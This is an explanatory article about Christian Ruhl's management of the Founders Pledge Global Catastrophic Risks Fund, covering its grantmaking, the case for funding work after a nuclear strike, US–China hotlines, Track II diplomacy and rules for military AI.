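# Christian Ruhl and the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund

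## Who is Christian Ruhl, and how does the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund work?

Christian Ruhl is a researcher and grantmaker who works on global catastrophic risks, meaning dangers that could kill hundreds of millions of people or cripple civilisation worldwide. Ruhl managed the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund (GCR Fund) after its launch in 2022. The fund is a pool of donations at Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises technology entrepreneurs on giving. The fund pays for work against nuclear war, engineered pandemics, dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) and war between the great powers, chiefly the United States, China and Russia. Ruhl now works on biosecurity at Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy.

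### Founders Pledge and its pooled funds

Founders Pledge asks the founders of technology companies to promise a share of their business proceeds to charity, and then helps them decide where to give it. In Founders Pledge's *Change and Continuity*, David Goldberg recalls starting to build the organisation in 2015. By January 2025 members had pledged more than $10 billion and donated over $1 billion, according to Founders Pledge's *Who we are*. Much of the donated money went to causes the members chose themselves. Founders Pledge says in *10 of Founders Pledge's biggest grants* that over ten years it moved a little over $323 million to charities that its own research rated as high-impact.

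A donor who wants to follow Founders Pledge's research can give to a recommended charity or leave the choice to a fund. Founders Pledge opened its first two funds in 2020, for climate change and for global health and development. It added the Patient Philanthropy Fund in 2021 and the GCR Fund in 2022. Anyone can contribute to the GCR Fund, member or not. Donors give up control over individual grants. In return, a full-time researcher looks for opportunities for them, and they can help fund projects too large for one person to support.

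### How the managers choose grants

Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, the fund's public page, sets out three aims for the managers: make large catastrophes less likely, limit the damage if one happens, and get better at spotting new dangers. It also lists what they consider when they evaluate a grant, including counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. If another funder would have paid for a project anyway, the fund's money changes little, so the managers look for gaps that others have left. This approach is based on the idea of neglectedness, which is how little money or effort a problem receives relative to its importance.

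They also consider how strong the organisation is, whether they trust their partners, whether the opportunity will soon pass, and whether the work could do harm, for instance by spreading knowledge that someone could use to build a weapon. Some grants pay for practical things such as protective equipment. Others are "hits-based" bets, which may well fail but would help a great many people if they succeeded.

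The items on the list are not weighted, so two careful managers could apply it and fund quite different things. Which grants the fund makes therefore depends a good deal on what its managers believe about the risks.

That dependence grows with active grantmaking, in which the managers help to design or start a project instead of choosing among applications. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* lists four steps: identify something that should exist but does not, find the right team, work out the agenda with them, and provide the first money. Its example is a forum at the US National Academy of Sciences for people who run unofficial talks between rival countries. Diplomats call such talks Track II when all the participants are unofficial, and Track 1.5 when officials also take part.

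The managers normally review grants every quarter, though they can pay sooner when a promising grant is urgent. Founders Pledge takes nothing from the fund for staff or overheads, which it covers from other income. On the donation site every.org, it asks charities not to send unsolicited applications and promises to publicise any application round it opens. Founders Pledge's *Our Funds* does invite requests for funding, but its *Requests for funding* currently restricts that invitation to education and job-training programmes in low- and middle-income countries, which excludes groups working on nuclear war. Refusing unsolicited applications saves a small team from reading hundreds of proposals, but the managers may never hear about a good organisation outside their networks.

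This process produces two kinds of grant. A direct grant comes from the fund's own money, sometimes alongside other funders. For an advised grant, the fund's managers find, evaluate and recommend the project, and an outside philanthropist pays for it separately. Three advised grants from 2023 and early 2024 total about $5.7 million, more than the roughly $3.6 million that Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* says the fund itself had paid out by the end of 2025. Counting only direct grants would therefore leave out most of the money that Ruhl and colleagues influenced, but giving the fund full credit for the advised grants would require assuming that the outside donors had no comparable use for their money.

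### The launch announcement

Ruhl, posting as christian.r, announced the fund on 26 October 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* (christian.r, 2022) lists the risks the fund would address, which are war between great powers, nuclear war, AI, biological catastrophe and threats from newer technologies. The fund would also support research methods such as probabilistic forecasting and experimental wargaming.

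The fund stood out for its emphasis on international stability. Ruhl treated relations between the great powers as a common factor in several of the largest risks, so work on those relations could reduce more than one risk at a time. For example, in *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, published that same year, Ruhl (2022) described military AI as a threat multiplier. It speeds up decisions and encourages operators to trust the machine too readily. It also adds complexity, which makes accidents and escalation more likely, and it can feed a destabilising arms competition. Each of these effects raises the odds of a war between states.

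The idea fits some items on the list better than others. A clash over Taiwan is by definition a matter of great-power relations. A laboratory accident or a natural pandemic, both of which the announcement also covers, can begin without any rivalry, and better relations would help mainly with the response. Ruhl did not claim that every risk depends on geopolitics. The announcement calls international security "a current specialty" and says the fund is expected to broaden as the team grows, so the emphasis partly reflects what its staff already knew.

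Ruhl also wanted to attract two kinds of donor. Longtermists believe that protecting people in the far future is among the most important things anyone can do, and they care about catastrophes mainly because one might cut that future short. Other donors want to prevent mass death in their own lifetimes. Ruhl argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify some of the work without appealing to distant generations, and that the same projects often serve both aims. Ruhl's example was an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, a proposed confidence-building measure for military AI. It could make today's autonomous weapons less destabilising and give states a starting point for governing far more powerful systems later.

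This convergence has limits. According to the announcement, some grants would serve mainly near-term concerns and others mainly longtermist ones. A donor who accepts only one of these outlooks therefore pays for some grants based on the other.

### Give now or invest

Founders Pledge already had a fund for large-scale risks, the Patient Philanthropy Fund, when Ruhl launched this one. The older fund pools donations and invests them, initially in a global stock index fund (Founders Pledge, *Introducing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*). It holds the money until its managers see an unusually good moment to spend it, which may be decades away. In *How the patient philanthropy and global catastrophic risks funds work together* (2022), Ruhl and his colleague Tom Barnes write that a donor's choice between the two funds depends on a few uncertain beliefs: how fast investments will grow, how soon the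 main dangers will arrive, whether anything done today can reduce them, how much future people count, and whether some later crisis will need an enormous sum at once.

If investments return 5 per cent a year after inflation, for example, a dollar grows to about $4.30 in thirty years. Waiting reduces risk more if no catastrophe comes in the meantime and a dollar spent then still buys more than about a quarter of the risk reduction it buys now. Someone who expects the worst dangers within ten years should give now, regardless of investment returns.

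Ruhl and Barnes illustrate this with three invented donors. Alex expects powerful AI to grow out of current machine-learning methods and thinks well of current safety research, so Alex puts 80 per cent into the GCR Fund and 20 per cent into the patient fund. Bo does the reverse, expecting a different kind of AI against which present work may prove useless. Carol thinks it equally likely that only people now alive matter, or that the long-term future matters overwhelmingly and most threats to it lie in later centuries, so Carol splits the money equally between the two funds.

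They admit that splitting a donation between funds can reduce its expected impact. A strict maximiser who thinks one fund has even 2 per cent more expected impact would give it everything. They answer that nobody can trust so fine an estimate under such deep uncertainty. An even split in that case would also give up only about 1 per cent of the expected good. But if a donor thinks one fund is ten times better than the other, an even split gives up 45 per cent. They offer such a donor the reasoning behind Carol's choice, known as worldview diversification. When two moral outlooks both seem plausible and no argument is likely to settle the matter soon, each gets a share of the budget. This rule is defensible, but it does not follow from maximising expected value, so a donor has to accept it on its own merits.

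### Ruhl's training and earlier work

The emphasis on international stability matches Ruhl's background. Ruhl graduated from Williams College in 2017, then took two master's degrees at Cambridge, one in the history and philosophy of science and one in international relations and politics. The dissertations were on early modern submarines and Cold War nuclear strategy, according to Ruhl's Founders Pledge biography. Ruhl then managed a research programme on power, technology and the future of the global order at Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs think tank, and joined Founders Pledge in November 2021.

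Two publications from Ruhl's years at Perry World House anticipate the work of the fund. In *Cyberspace and Geopolitics*, Ruhl, Hollis and colleagues (2020) examined efforts to agree on "cyber norms", shared expectations about how states and others should behave online. The paper grew out of a workshop with some three dozen officials, company representatives and scholars. In 2015 a United Nations expert group had agreed on eleven voluntary norms, including one against damaging critical infrastructure. Russia, a member of the group, reportedly launched a cyber attack on Ukrainian infrastructure afterwards, and in 2017 the group failed to agree on a report. Ruhl and colleagues identified four weaknesses in the effort, including a "dearth of great power cooperation" and a lack of clear incentives to comply. They recommended research comparing the norms with what states actually do. In his later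 writing on hotlines between Washington and Beijing, Ruhl returned to the gap between an arrangement on paper and its use in a crisis.

The other publication, *How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future* (Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues, 2021), with Ruhl as fourth author, urged intelligence agencies to state their predictions as numbers and score their accuracy. Its cautionary example is the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the plan a 30 per cent chance of success, but the report to President Kennedy called this "a fair chance", which he took as encouragement. One remedy is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives an event a 20 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it does not happen and 0.64 if it does. A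 lower average over many questions indicates better forecasting.

Ciocca and colleagues suggest that a president's adviser who saw the risk of war with China rise from 10 to 20 per cent could respond by shifting forces or opening diplomatic channels. The method is also weakest here, because it takes many resolved questions to tell good forecasters from bad ones by their scores, and great-power wars are too rare to provide them. A good record on smaller questions is at best indirect evidence that a forecaster can predict such a war.

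### Colleagues, and the date of departure

Ruhl ran the fund with the help of other Founders Pledge researchers. Giving What We Can's *Election Candidate*, a 2023 profile of the fund on a site for donors, names Ruhl as Fund Manager but attributes the basis for the grants to the whole Founders Pledge research team. Matt Lerner had headed that team since July 2021, some months before Ruhl arrived. Barnes wrote a report on advanced AI as well as the post on the two funds. Stephen Clare was writing for Founders Pledge as early as 2020, and Rosie Bettle also contributed to the research. The 2022 announcement presents the fund as an outgrowth of the organisation's existing research on great-power conflict.

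Ruhl started at Founders Pledge as a researcher and later became Global Catastrophic Risks Lead and manager of the fund. The sources disagree about when that role ended. Open Philanthropy's *Christian Ruhl* says Ruhl joined Open Philanthropy in June 2025 as Senior Program Associate for biosecurity, and describes the Founders Pledge job as a past one. Coefficient Giving's *Christian Ruhl* gives the same date and lists Ruhl's current post as Associate Program Officer for Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness. In the fund's report on 2025, Founders Pledge calls Ruhl "co-Fund lead for 2025 & part of 2026". Its staff page still listed Ruhl as the current lead in November 2026.

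The staff page is weak evidence. Founders Pledge's *Welcoming Dr. Libbie Prescott* introduced a new lead in January 2026 without mentioning Ruhl, and by September the organisation was naming Lerner as head of the programme. Old biographies also remain online elsewhere. In August 2026, Lawfare's *Christian Ruhl* still listed him as the fund's manager.

The phrase in the 2025 report is harder to dismiss, because someone wrote it deliberately and included dates. Ruhl may have kept a part-time or advisory role after changing employers, or the report may be wrong. No source shows which is true. June 2025 is the better supported date for the job change, since the new employer gives it twice. How much say Ruhl had over the fund's grants in the second half of that year is unknown.

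Open Philanthropy gave Founders Pledge $4 million in April 2025, two months before Ruhl moved between the two organizations. The grant was for general running costs over two years (Founders Pledge, 2025).

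## Why did Ruhl want funders to plan for what happens after a nuclear strike?

Most foundations that work on nuclear risk try to prevent the first nuclear explosion by funding arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament. In Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the right of boom* (2023), Ruhl argued that they should spend much more on what happens afterwards, and above all on keeping a small nuclear war from becoming a large one. The title refers to a timeline on which the "boom" is the first nuclear explosion. Work to the left of it tries to prevent it, while work to the right includes limiting or ending a nuclear war, sheltering civilians, growing food in a darkened climate and planning for the politics of the aftermath. Some work belongs on both sides. Deterrence, for example, may prevent a second strike after the first.

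### Why the largest wars come first

Ruhl started with an idea from global health charity, the impact multiplier, which is a feature of a funding opportunity that makes it better than the alternatives by some factor. One example is helping the world's poorest people instead of people in rich countries, because the same money does far more for the poorest. Independent multipliers can be multiplied together, so a grant with one feature that makes it ten times better and another that makes it five times better is fifty times better overall. This kind of reasoning led health donors to insecticide-treated bednets, and Ruhl was looking for "the nuclear equivalent of mosquito nets", a phrase he took from the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis.

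His first candidate was the size of the war. If a nuclear terrorist attack would kill 100,000 people and an all-out nuclear war would kill 1 billion, preventing the war is worth 10,000 times as much, all else equal.

In *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a longer guide from that July, Ruhl (2023) added that damage probably grows faster than the number of weapons. The Hiroshima bomb killed 70,000 to 140,000 people, so simple multiplication gives 7 to 14 million deaths for a hundred such bombs. But Ruhl cites Xia and colleagues' 2022 model of a war between India and Pakistan, in which a hundred bombs of that size kill 27 million people directly and could starve more than 250 million. The starvation comes from nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked out sunlight. Scientists dispute how severe this cooling would be. Reisner and colleagues modelled the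 same war in 2018 and found at most half a degree of cooling, mostly near the poles.

The factor of 10,000 compares only deaths, and Ruhl says in a footnote that all else is not equal. A funder also needs to know how likely each event is and how much of the danger a grant could remove. If all-out war were a hundred times less likely than the terrorist attack and a hundred times harder to do anything about, the advantage would disappear.

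Vasco Grilo raised the issue of probability in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*. Deaths in past wars roughly follow a power law, with an exponent that Grilo puts at about 1.6. With that exponent, wars at least 10,000 times as deadly are about 2.5 million times rarer (10,000 to the power of 1.6). A funder who counts only expected deaths would then worry more about smaller wars.

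But the curve describes wars in general, most of which involve no country with thousands of warheads. Estimates for nuclear war are quite different. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez averaged several and got a 1.1 per cent chance per year of any nuclear war. A war between the United States and Russia, the most dangerous pairing, accounts for about a third of that, at 0.38 per cent. The estimates are rough, and not every such war would be all-out, but the risk is high enough to keep large wars the top priority. The estimates do not measure tractability, meaning how much difference a grant could make.

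### Using neglect as a guide

Ruhl says nobody really knows what a donor who fears a war between the United States and Russia should fund. Specialists disagree about whether even a promise never to use nuclear weapons first would make the world safer. Historians cannot rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons. There have been too few nuclear wars for forecasters to test their accuracy, and players in a wargame may behave nothing like leaders in a crisis.

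Ruhl extends this doubt to disarmament. States that gave up nuclear weapons might turn to biological ones, which could be worse because a stolen or leaked pathogen can spread around the world. As evidence, he points out that Britain, France and the United States lost interest in biological weapons between the 1950s and 1970s as their nuclear arsenals grew. Grilo reasonably asked whether the reverse had happened since 1986, as the world's stockpile fell from about 64,000 warheads to 9,400, a period Ruhl's evidence does not cover.

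Ruhl responded to this uncertainty with robust diversification, an idea from Founders Pledge's research on climate giving. A donor combines strategies that fail under different conditions and favours those that still work in the worst cases. Arms control and deterrence both lose much of their value once a nuclear war starts. A plan for stopping the war is useful only if deterrence fails, but it may then be one of the few useful things left.

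That still leaves a long list of things to fund, so Ruhl turned to neglectedness. In a field that few people have worked on, the best projects are probably still unfunded. The argument works only if others have stayed away for bad reasons. Ruhl offers eight possible explanations for why they have, and several look bad. James Acton, co-director of the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, told him that people on the left avoid the subject because it might justify new low-yield weapons, while people on the right fear looking like Dr Strangelove. Researchers may also assume that no foundation would pay for such work, and so never ask. But two of the eight explanations, that the work might be futile and that it might be dangerous, would be good reasons to stay away.

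### One dollar in thirty

To measure the neglect, Ruhl went through the nuclear grants in the Peace and Security Funding Index, a database of foundation giving, and checked them against other funders' records. He counted every grant that might be for work on the aftermath of a nuclear strike. The 19 entries on his list total about $16.7 million, compared with roughly half a billion dollars for everything else between 2012 and 2022. Work on the aftermath therefore received at most about one-thirtieth of the money.

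Ruhl calls this an upper bound because he counted generously. About a fifth of the $16.7 million comes from grants he marked "unclear", and one $500,000 grant to the University of California at Berkeley seems to appear twice. Acton thought the true share was even lower and said he "would be pretty surprised if it was as much as 1-in-30." Acton had a stake in the question, since a Carnegie project he leads later received a Founders Pledge grant for this kind of work. Ruhl also admits that he may have missed or mislabelled some grants, and the database is weaker outside the United States. Still, the missing grants would have to be large to change the result much.

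About three-quarters of the money on the list paid for research on the climate effects of nuclear war or on feeding people afterwards. Only one grant, $400,000 to George Washington University, was clearly for controlling escalation. That is less than a tenth of one per cent of the total, so the work Ruhl cared about most was far more neglected than his headline figure suggests.

Ruhl went on to treat the ratio as a possible multiplier of 30 or more. This assumes that every doubling of spending produces the same benefit, and that work on either side of the boom is equally important and tractable. Under those assumptions, the next dollar does 30 times as much good on the side with a thirtieth of the money. If right-of-boom work is only a thirtieth as tractable, that advantage disappears. The ratio is therefore a reason to favor right-of-boom work, but it doesn't establish that the work is effective.

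### Is any of this worth the money?

In the July guide, Ruhl also considers whether nuclear philanthropy as a whole is cost-effective. He added more estimates to Rodriguez's, averaged them in a different way and got a 0.986 per cent chance of nuclear war per year. The figure is less precise than its three decimal places suggest because, as he notes, the estimates he combined describe different events. Some cover any nuclear use, and others only wars that kill at least a million people. He also cites Martin Hellman, who guesses about 1 per cent a year but allows anything from 0.1 to 10 per cent. Over a century, 0.1 per cent a year adds up to a risk of about one in ten, and 1 per cent a year to nearly two in three.

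In an appendix, Ruhl sets out a break-even test that compares nuclear funding with cash transfers to very poor people. The test is easier to follow with another benchmark from the appendix, the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets and saves a life for about $3,845. Ruhl estimates that doubling private nuclear funding would cost $32.1 million a year, enough to save about 8,350 lives through bednets. He assumes that the world has 9 billion people, that a catastrophe would kill a tenth of them, and that doubling the funding would cut the risk by 1 per cent. On those figures, the extra funding would save at least as many lives as bednets if the yearly chance of such a catastrophe is at least 0.093 per cent, or about one in 1,100.

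That is a fairly low bar. If the chance of a war between the United States and Russia is 0.38 per cent a year, the funding passes as long as one such war in four would kill a tenth of humanity. But the assumption that doubling the funding cuts the risk by 1 per cent is a guess, and Ruhl says the entire calculation depends on it. If the cut is only 0.1 per cent, the catastrophe would have to be almost as likely as nuclear war of any kind for the funding to pass, and bednets would be the better use of the money. The test also covers nuclear philanthropy in general, so it gives no reason to prefer planning for the aftermath of a strike to preventing one, or the reverse.

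Ruhl cites the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons in the 1990s, to show that small grants can have large effects. Two foundations had spent perhaps $10 million on work that contributed to the legislation, including a study led by Ash Carter, later Secretary of Defense. The government then spent about $5 billion. If the foundations deserve 10 per cent of the credit, each dollar they spent led to $50 of public spending. The 10 per cent is another guess, and Ruhl picked a famous success, whereas a fair average would include the policy studies that led to no public spending.

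### Could anyone keep a nuclear war small?

Ruhl argues that nobody knows whether a nuclear war would escalate despite plans to limit it, because no two nuclear powers have ever fought one. Limiting a war might even be easier than preventing it. Given the string of near misses during the Cold War, it would be reckless to rely on luck and have no plan for what to do after a nuclear strike.

This is a good argument for studying the question but a much weaker one for moving a large share of the field's money, because not knowing whether something works is also a reason to doubt that it does. The objection also holds even if escalation is not certain, as long as researchers and foundations cannot influence it. Both sides would have to limit the war, and Ruhl himself cites Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel's finding that Chinese experts doubt anyone could control escalation after a first nuclear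 strike. Civil defence has a somewhat better record. On a podcast from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Ruhl described about 400 people who survived the bombing of Nagasaki in hillside caves close to ground zero. Their survival shows that shelter can work against a single bomb, but not that it would work in a war with thousands.

Others worry that planning is itself dangerous, because leaders who come to think they could win or survive a nuclear war may be more willing to start one. Ruhl accepts that this is a fair concern. Whether it outweighs the benefits depends on how much preparations would reduce deaths in a war and how much they would raise the chance of one, and nobody has measured either. If preparations cut deaths by 20 per cent, for example, they do more good than harm as long as they raise the chance of war by less than 25 per cent.

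Ruhl's best reply is about accidents, which preparing for the aftermath of a nuclear strike is unlikely to cause. On the podcast he compared right-of-boom work to seatbelts and airbags. Fear of crashing may make people drive carefully, but it does not help with drunk drivers or failed brakes, and nuclear forces are also vulnerable to bad judgment and equipment failure. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Soviet submarine captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and one officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to agree.

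He is less convincing on wars that leaders choose. In the report, Ruhl suggests that civil defence could deter an attacker by making the results of a strike less certain. Grilo countered that uncertainty is a standard explanation for war. On the podcast, Ruhl argued that leaders barely distinguish between 100 million and 200 million deaths, so reducing the toll would not tempt them into war. He then suggested that a nuclear threat might be more credible if carrying it out did not destroy one's own country. That would mean leaders do care about the scale of the damage, and critics fear that very increase in the credibility of nuclear threats.

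The reply works best for nuclear winter. Ruhl doubts that leaders think about it much, and many of its victims would be poor people far from the fighting. Changing targets to put less soot into the air could save a great many of them without making war look more attractive to leaders.

### Government planners and late money

Governments already do some of this work. US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, plans for what to do if deterrence fails. Much of the work is secret, so Ruhl could not find out how much it spends, and the one-in-thirty figure covers only private money. He believes only pockets of the government take the subject seriously. He likes a story about Herman Kahn, the Cold War strategist, who told Pentagon officials in the 1970s that his institute led the world in studying how to end a nuclear war because two junior staff had spent a couple of days on it.

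A fifty-year-old anecdote cannot show how much planning goes on today. Acton's better answer is that official interest is a reason to fund outside work, because it is easier to change policy on a subject that officials already care about. Military planners also tend to ask how to win, while an independent group can ask how to keep the most people alive in every country. This seems right as a case for the influence and quality of outside work, but it doesn't establish how neglected the work is once public money is counted.

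Grilo also objected that Ruhl's ratio counted past spending, when nearly all spending to the right of boom would come after a war had started. If there were a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a full-scale war, and the world would then spend $1 trillion on the response, the expected spending would be $1 billion a year, far more than the roughly $30 million that foundations put into prevention. Even if money spent before a war did 30 times as much good as money spent after it started, prevention and response would do about the same amount of good.

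Ruhl answered that a war could be over before donors had time to give, and that it might wipe out their wealth. New technologies and policies also take years to develop. His colleague Johannes Ackva thought a factor of 30 was far too low and the right number was probably in the thousands. For some things it might be infinite, since no amount of money can set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow while they are exchanging missiles. At a factor of 1,000, Grilo's $1 billion would be equivalent to $1 million, and right-of-boom work would again count as neglected. Ruhl and Ackva are clearly right about hotlines, war plans and targeting policy. Grilo's point is stronger for relief and rebuilding, where governments would spend heavily if they still could.

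### The public case

In August 2023 Ruhl made the argument about funding in an article for the news site Vox, written with Matthew Gentzel of Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Gentzel had also reviewed the nuclear guide. The next month Ruhl answered readers' questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in *AMA* (short for "ask me anything"), and quoted the Vox article on what private donors can add. He wrote that government agencies and defence contractors also pay outside researchers, but mostly for work that supports existing programmes and the conventional wisdom.

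Ruhl's main evidence that the field needed money was the departure of its largest funder, the MacArthur Foundation. Foundations had been giving about $47 million a year to nuclear security. MacArthur supplied around $15 million of that and was making its last grants in 2023. That left about $32 million a year. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ruhl compared this with the budget of *Oppenheimer*, which was $100 million, or about three times as much.

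The comparison is memorable and roughly accurate, but the $32 million figure is less certain than it sounds. The funding index showed $32.1 million for 2021, before MacArthur had finished leaving, so the amount that remained may have been smaller. A donor also can't use a film's budget to estimate what another million dollars would achieve.

### The forecast for 2026

One questioner in the *AMA* session asked Ruhl what would be different in a few years if the right-of-boom report did better than in 95 per cent of possible outcomes. Looking three years ahead, Ruhl wrote that right-of-boom work might make up a quarter of nuclear funding, and the total might be ten times as large. There would also be major public and private programmes on limiting and ending wars among three nuclear powers. Now that the three years are up, his answer gives a standard to measure against, although missing it does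 not make Ruhl a bad forecaster, because he was describing the best case.

A tenfold rise would bring funding to more than $300 million a year, including about $80 million for right-of-boom work. The funding index runs about two years behind, so there is no exact total for 2026, but the sums known so far are much smaller. The most important new source is the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a group of funders that gave $5.44 million to 12 projects in its first call for proposals. Even if all 12 projects had been right of boom, their funding would equal only about 7 per cent of the $80 million.

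The same call also supports Ruhl's claim that the field had plenty of good ideas but was short of money. According to Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the page of a fund that Gentzel co-manages, the Consortium received nearly 500 applications and judged more than $68 million of the proposals promising. It could fund about 8 per cent of that amount. It held a second call in May 2026. Longview, a founding member of the Consortium, prioritises the effects of new military technology on deterrence and competition between the nuclear powers. It lists escalation control and ending wars under "other areas we consider".

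## How did Ruhl apply the same reasoning to US–China rivalry, AI and pandemics?

Ruhl's nuclear work was mostly about what to do once a war had begun. He also wanted to reduce the rivalry that might start one, and he thought the same rivalry raised the danger from AI and engineered diseases. He and Stephen Clare developed this argument in Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, which examines William MacAskill's claim in *What We Owe the Future* that most of the risk humanity faces comes from scenarios with a hot or cold war between great powers.

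Ruhl and Clare describe seven effects of technological competition between great powers. Some make war more likely, some make accidents more likely, and others spread dangerous technologies. Governments that fear falling behind race for a military advantage, assume the worst about each other and keep their work secret, so fewer outsiders can notice mistakes. Such competition has sped up transformative technologies and sometimes caused them. The United States, for example, built the atomic bomb because it feared Germany would build one first.

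This evidence shows that rivalry can bring powerful technologies sooner, but it falls well short of MacAskill's claim because it doesn't show what share of all catastrophic risk comes from rivalry. Ruhl and Clare say they are unsure how large the effects are, and in some cases whether they raise or lower the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, presents a formal model of technology races in which, when two rivals are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A rivalry's intensity may therefore matter more than whether it exists.

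In the *AMA* session, Ruhl gave examples of how one danger could contribute to another. Russia might reconsider biological weapons if a long war used up its nuclear arsenal. A limited nuclear war in the Indo-Pacific could change who controls the supply of AI chips. Both examples are speculative, but they explain why he thought such a war would threaten more people than those it killed directly.

Ruhl and Clare worried most about tractability, because states have strong reasons to compete and people inside them have reasons to encourage competition. No foundation can change that, so the report suggests narrower projects, such as research on the safety culture of government agencies. Ruhl's own writing focused on helping rivals talk to each other.

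### The hotline that Beijing does not answer

A hotline is a channel that two governments set up before a crisis so that a leader can explain an accident before the other side reacts. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024), an article for the security site Lawfare, describes how Soviet diplomats sent telegrams before Washington and Moscow had a hotline: they gave them to a runner and hoped he would go straight to the Western Union office. The two governments signed their hotline agreement in 1963, a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Steven Miller explains the thinking in an essay for the Stanley Center (2020): a deliberate nuclear war seemed unlikely because it would be so devastating, so the main danger was a war that began through accident or misunderstanding.

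The United States and China have two publicly known hotlines, one set up for their leaders in 1998 and one added for their militaries in 2008. Ruhl published *Call me, maybe?*, a Founders Pledge report on hotlines, on 24 January 2023. Eleven days later, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin called his counterpart in Beijing, but the call went unanswered, according to Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*. The United States had also struggled to reach Chinese leaders in 2001, after China detained the crew of an American reconnaissance plane. President Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang Zemin. Condoleezza Rice finally got through to her counterpart at a barbecue in Argentina, according to Geographical's *Why the US and China's relationship is vital*.

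Part of the explanation is that China's leaders deliberate slowly as a group, which leaves a general no room to improvise on the phone with a rival, as Fortune (2023) reported after the balloon incident. Beijing also distrusts the purpose of the calls. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) quotes a Chinese defence spokesman who objected that Washington was asking for a hotline while building up its forces in the region. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* describes a further fear, that hotlines embolden the other side to take risks. Ruhl had used seatbelts to argue for preparing for nuclear war, but Chinese sceptics see the hotline as a seatbelt for a reckless driver, an image that gives Freeman and McFarland's *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026) its title.

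Ruhl's article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) recommends that the two countries agree on how to use the lines, set up a faster channel and harden the equipment to survive an attack. A funder could pay for meetings where the two sides discuss what a call would mean. It could also pay for technical work such as CATALINK, a secure and resilient communication system that the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024) promotes, but only governments can install such a system.

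Better hotline equipment does not help if Beijing chooses not to answer. A commentary from Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute in Honolulu, argues that another hotline would give false hope because China treats the lines as tools for manipulation. Ruhl accepts that setting up a hotline is not enough, but replies that China's silence is an even stronger reason to build a shared habit of using one. This is a reason to care about the problem, but it is not evidence that a foundation can fix it.

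The military line sometimes works. In 2020, when Chinese commanders feared a surprise American attack, General Mark Milley reportedly used it to reassure them. But China was the worried party then, so the call is weak evidence that Beijing would answer when it is angry. The case for hardening the lines is stronger, because once a war had started, both governments might badly want to talk but be unable to because the fighting had cut the lines.

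### The case for unofficial talks

Track II dialogues avoid some of these difficulties because the participants don't speak for their governments. In September 2023, Ruhl knew of only one unofficial or semi-official US–China dialogue on strategic nuclear issues. He estimated that another would cost about $250,000 a year, so $500,000 could triple the number. That is less than 2 per cent of what foundations were then spending on nuclear security. It would be very good value if dialogues help at all, but tripling their number may not triple the benefit, especially if the same few experts attend them all.

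Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, which Ruhl wrote, describes several ways the talks could help. They train a community of experts whom governments can later consult on technical subjects such as AI. They keep some contact going when official relations break down, and they let donors influence debate in closed societies where they cannot fund groups directly. Ruhl advises funders to consider how important the topic is, whether the organiser can attract the right people, and how ideas would reach policymakers. Talks can also do harm, for instance by passing on a dangerous capability or a false claim about one. Ruhl suggests that organisers put some topics off limits and ask participants for evidence when they make claims about capabilities.

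The best historical evidence is from the Cold War. Rani Martin studied the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists met, and their part in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Martin concluded that Track II at its best can significantly improve relations between rivals. Martin responded to the charge of picking a success by saying that the study was meant to show how large the best outcomes are, which matters if a few dialogues produce most of the benefit. Nobody knows how rare those outcomes are. If, for example, one dialogue in fifty succeeded and each ran for five years, a success would cost about $62 million at Ruhl's price, which could still be cheap for a major arms control treaty.

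Success also depends on whether governments listen. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023), an evidence review for the United States Institute of Peace, offers a model of which kind of dialogue may help in which circumstances. Circumstances in 2024 were mixed. China had given no substantive response to three American proposals for reducing nuclear risks, according to *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024). Ruhl could reasonably say that official silence makes unofficial contact more valuable, but that silence also leaves unclear who in Beijing would act on what the participants agreed.

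There was more progress on AI. Presidents Biden and Xi publicly resolved to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* credits years of work, including dialogues that the GCR Fund supported. Both the dialogues and an official US–China meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 came before the commitment, so the order of events alone cannot show which contributed to it.

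### Rules for autonomous weapons

Ruhl's main proposal on military AI also aimed to avoid misunderstandings. In his 2022 report on "killer robots", he argued that donors should support confidence-building measures, which are practical rules and exchanges of information that make accidents less dangerous. He did not think a treaty banning the weapons, which many campaigners want, was the most tractable option. He wanted the measures to start with the states most likely to use the weapons, even if that meant leaving most countries out.

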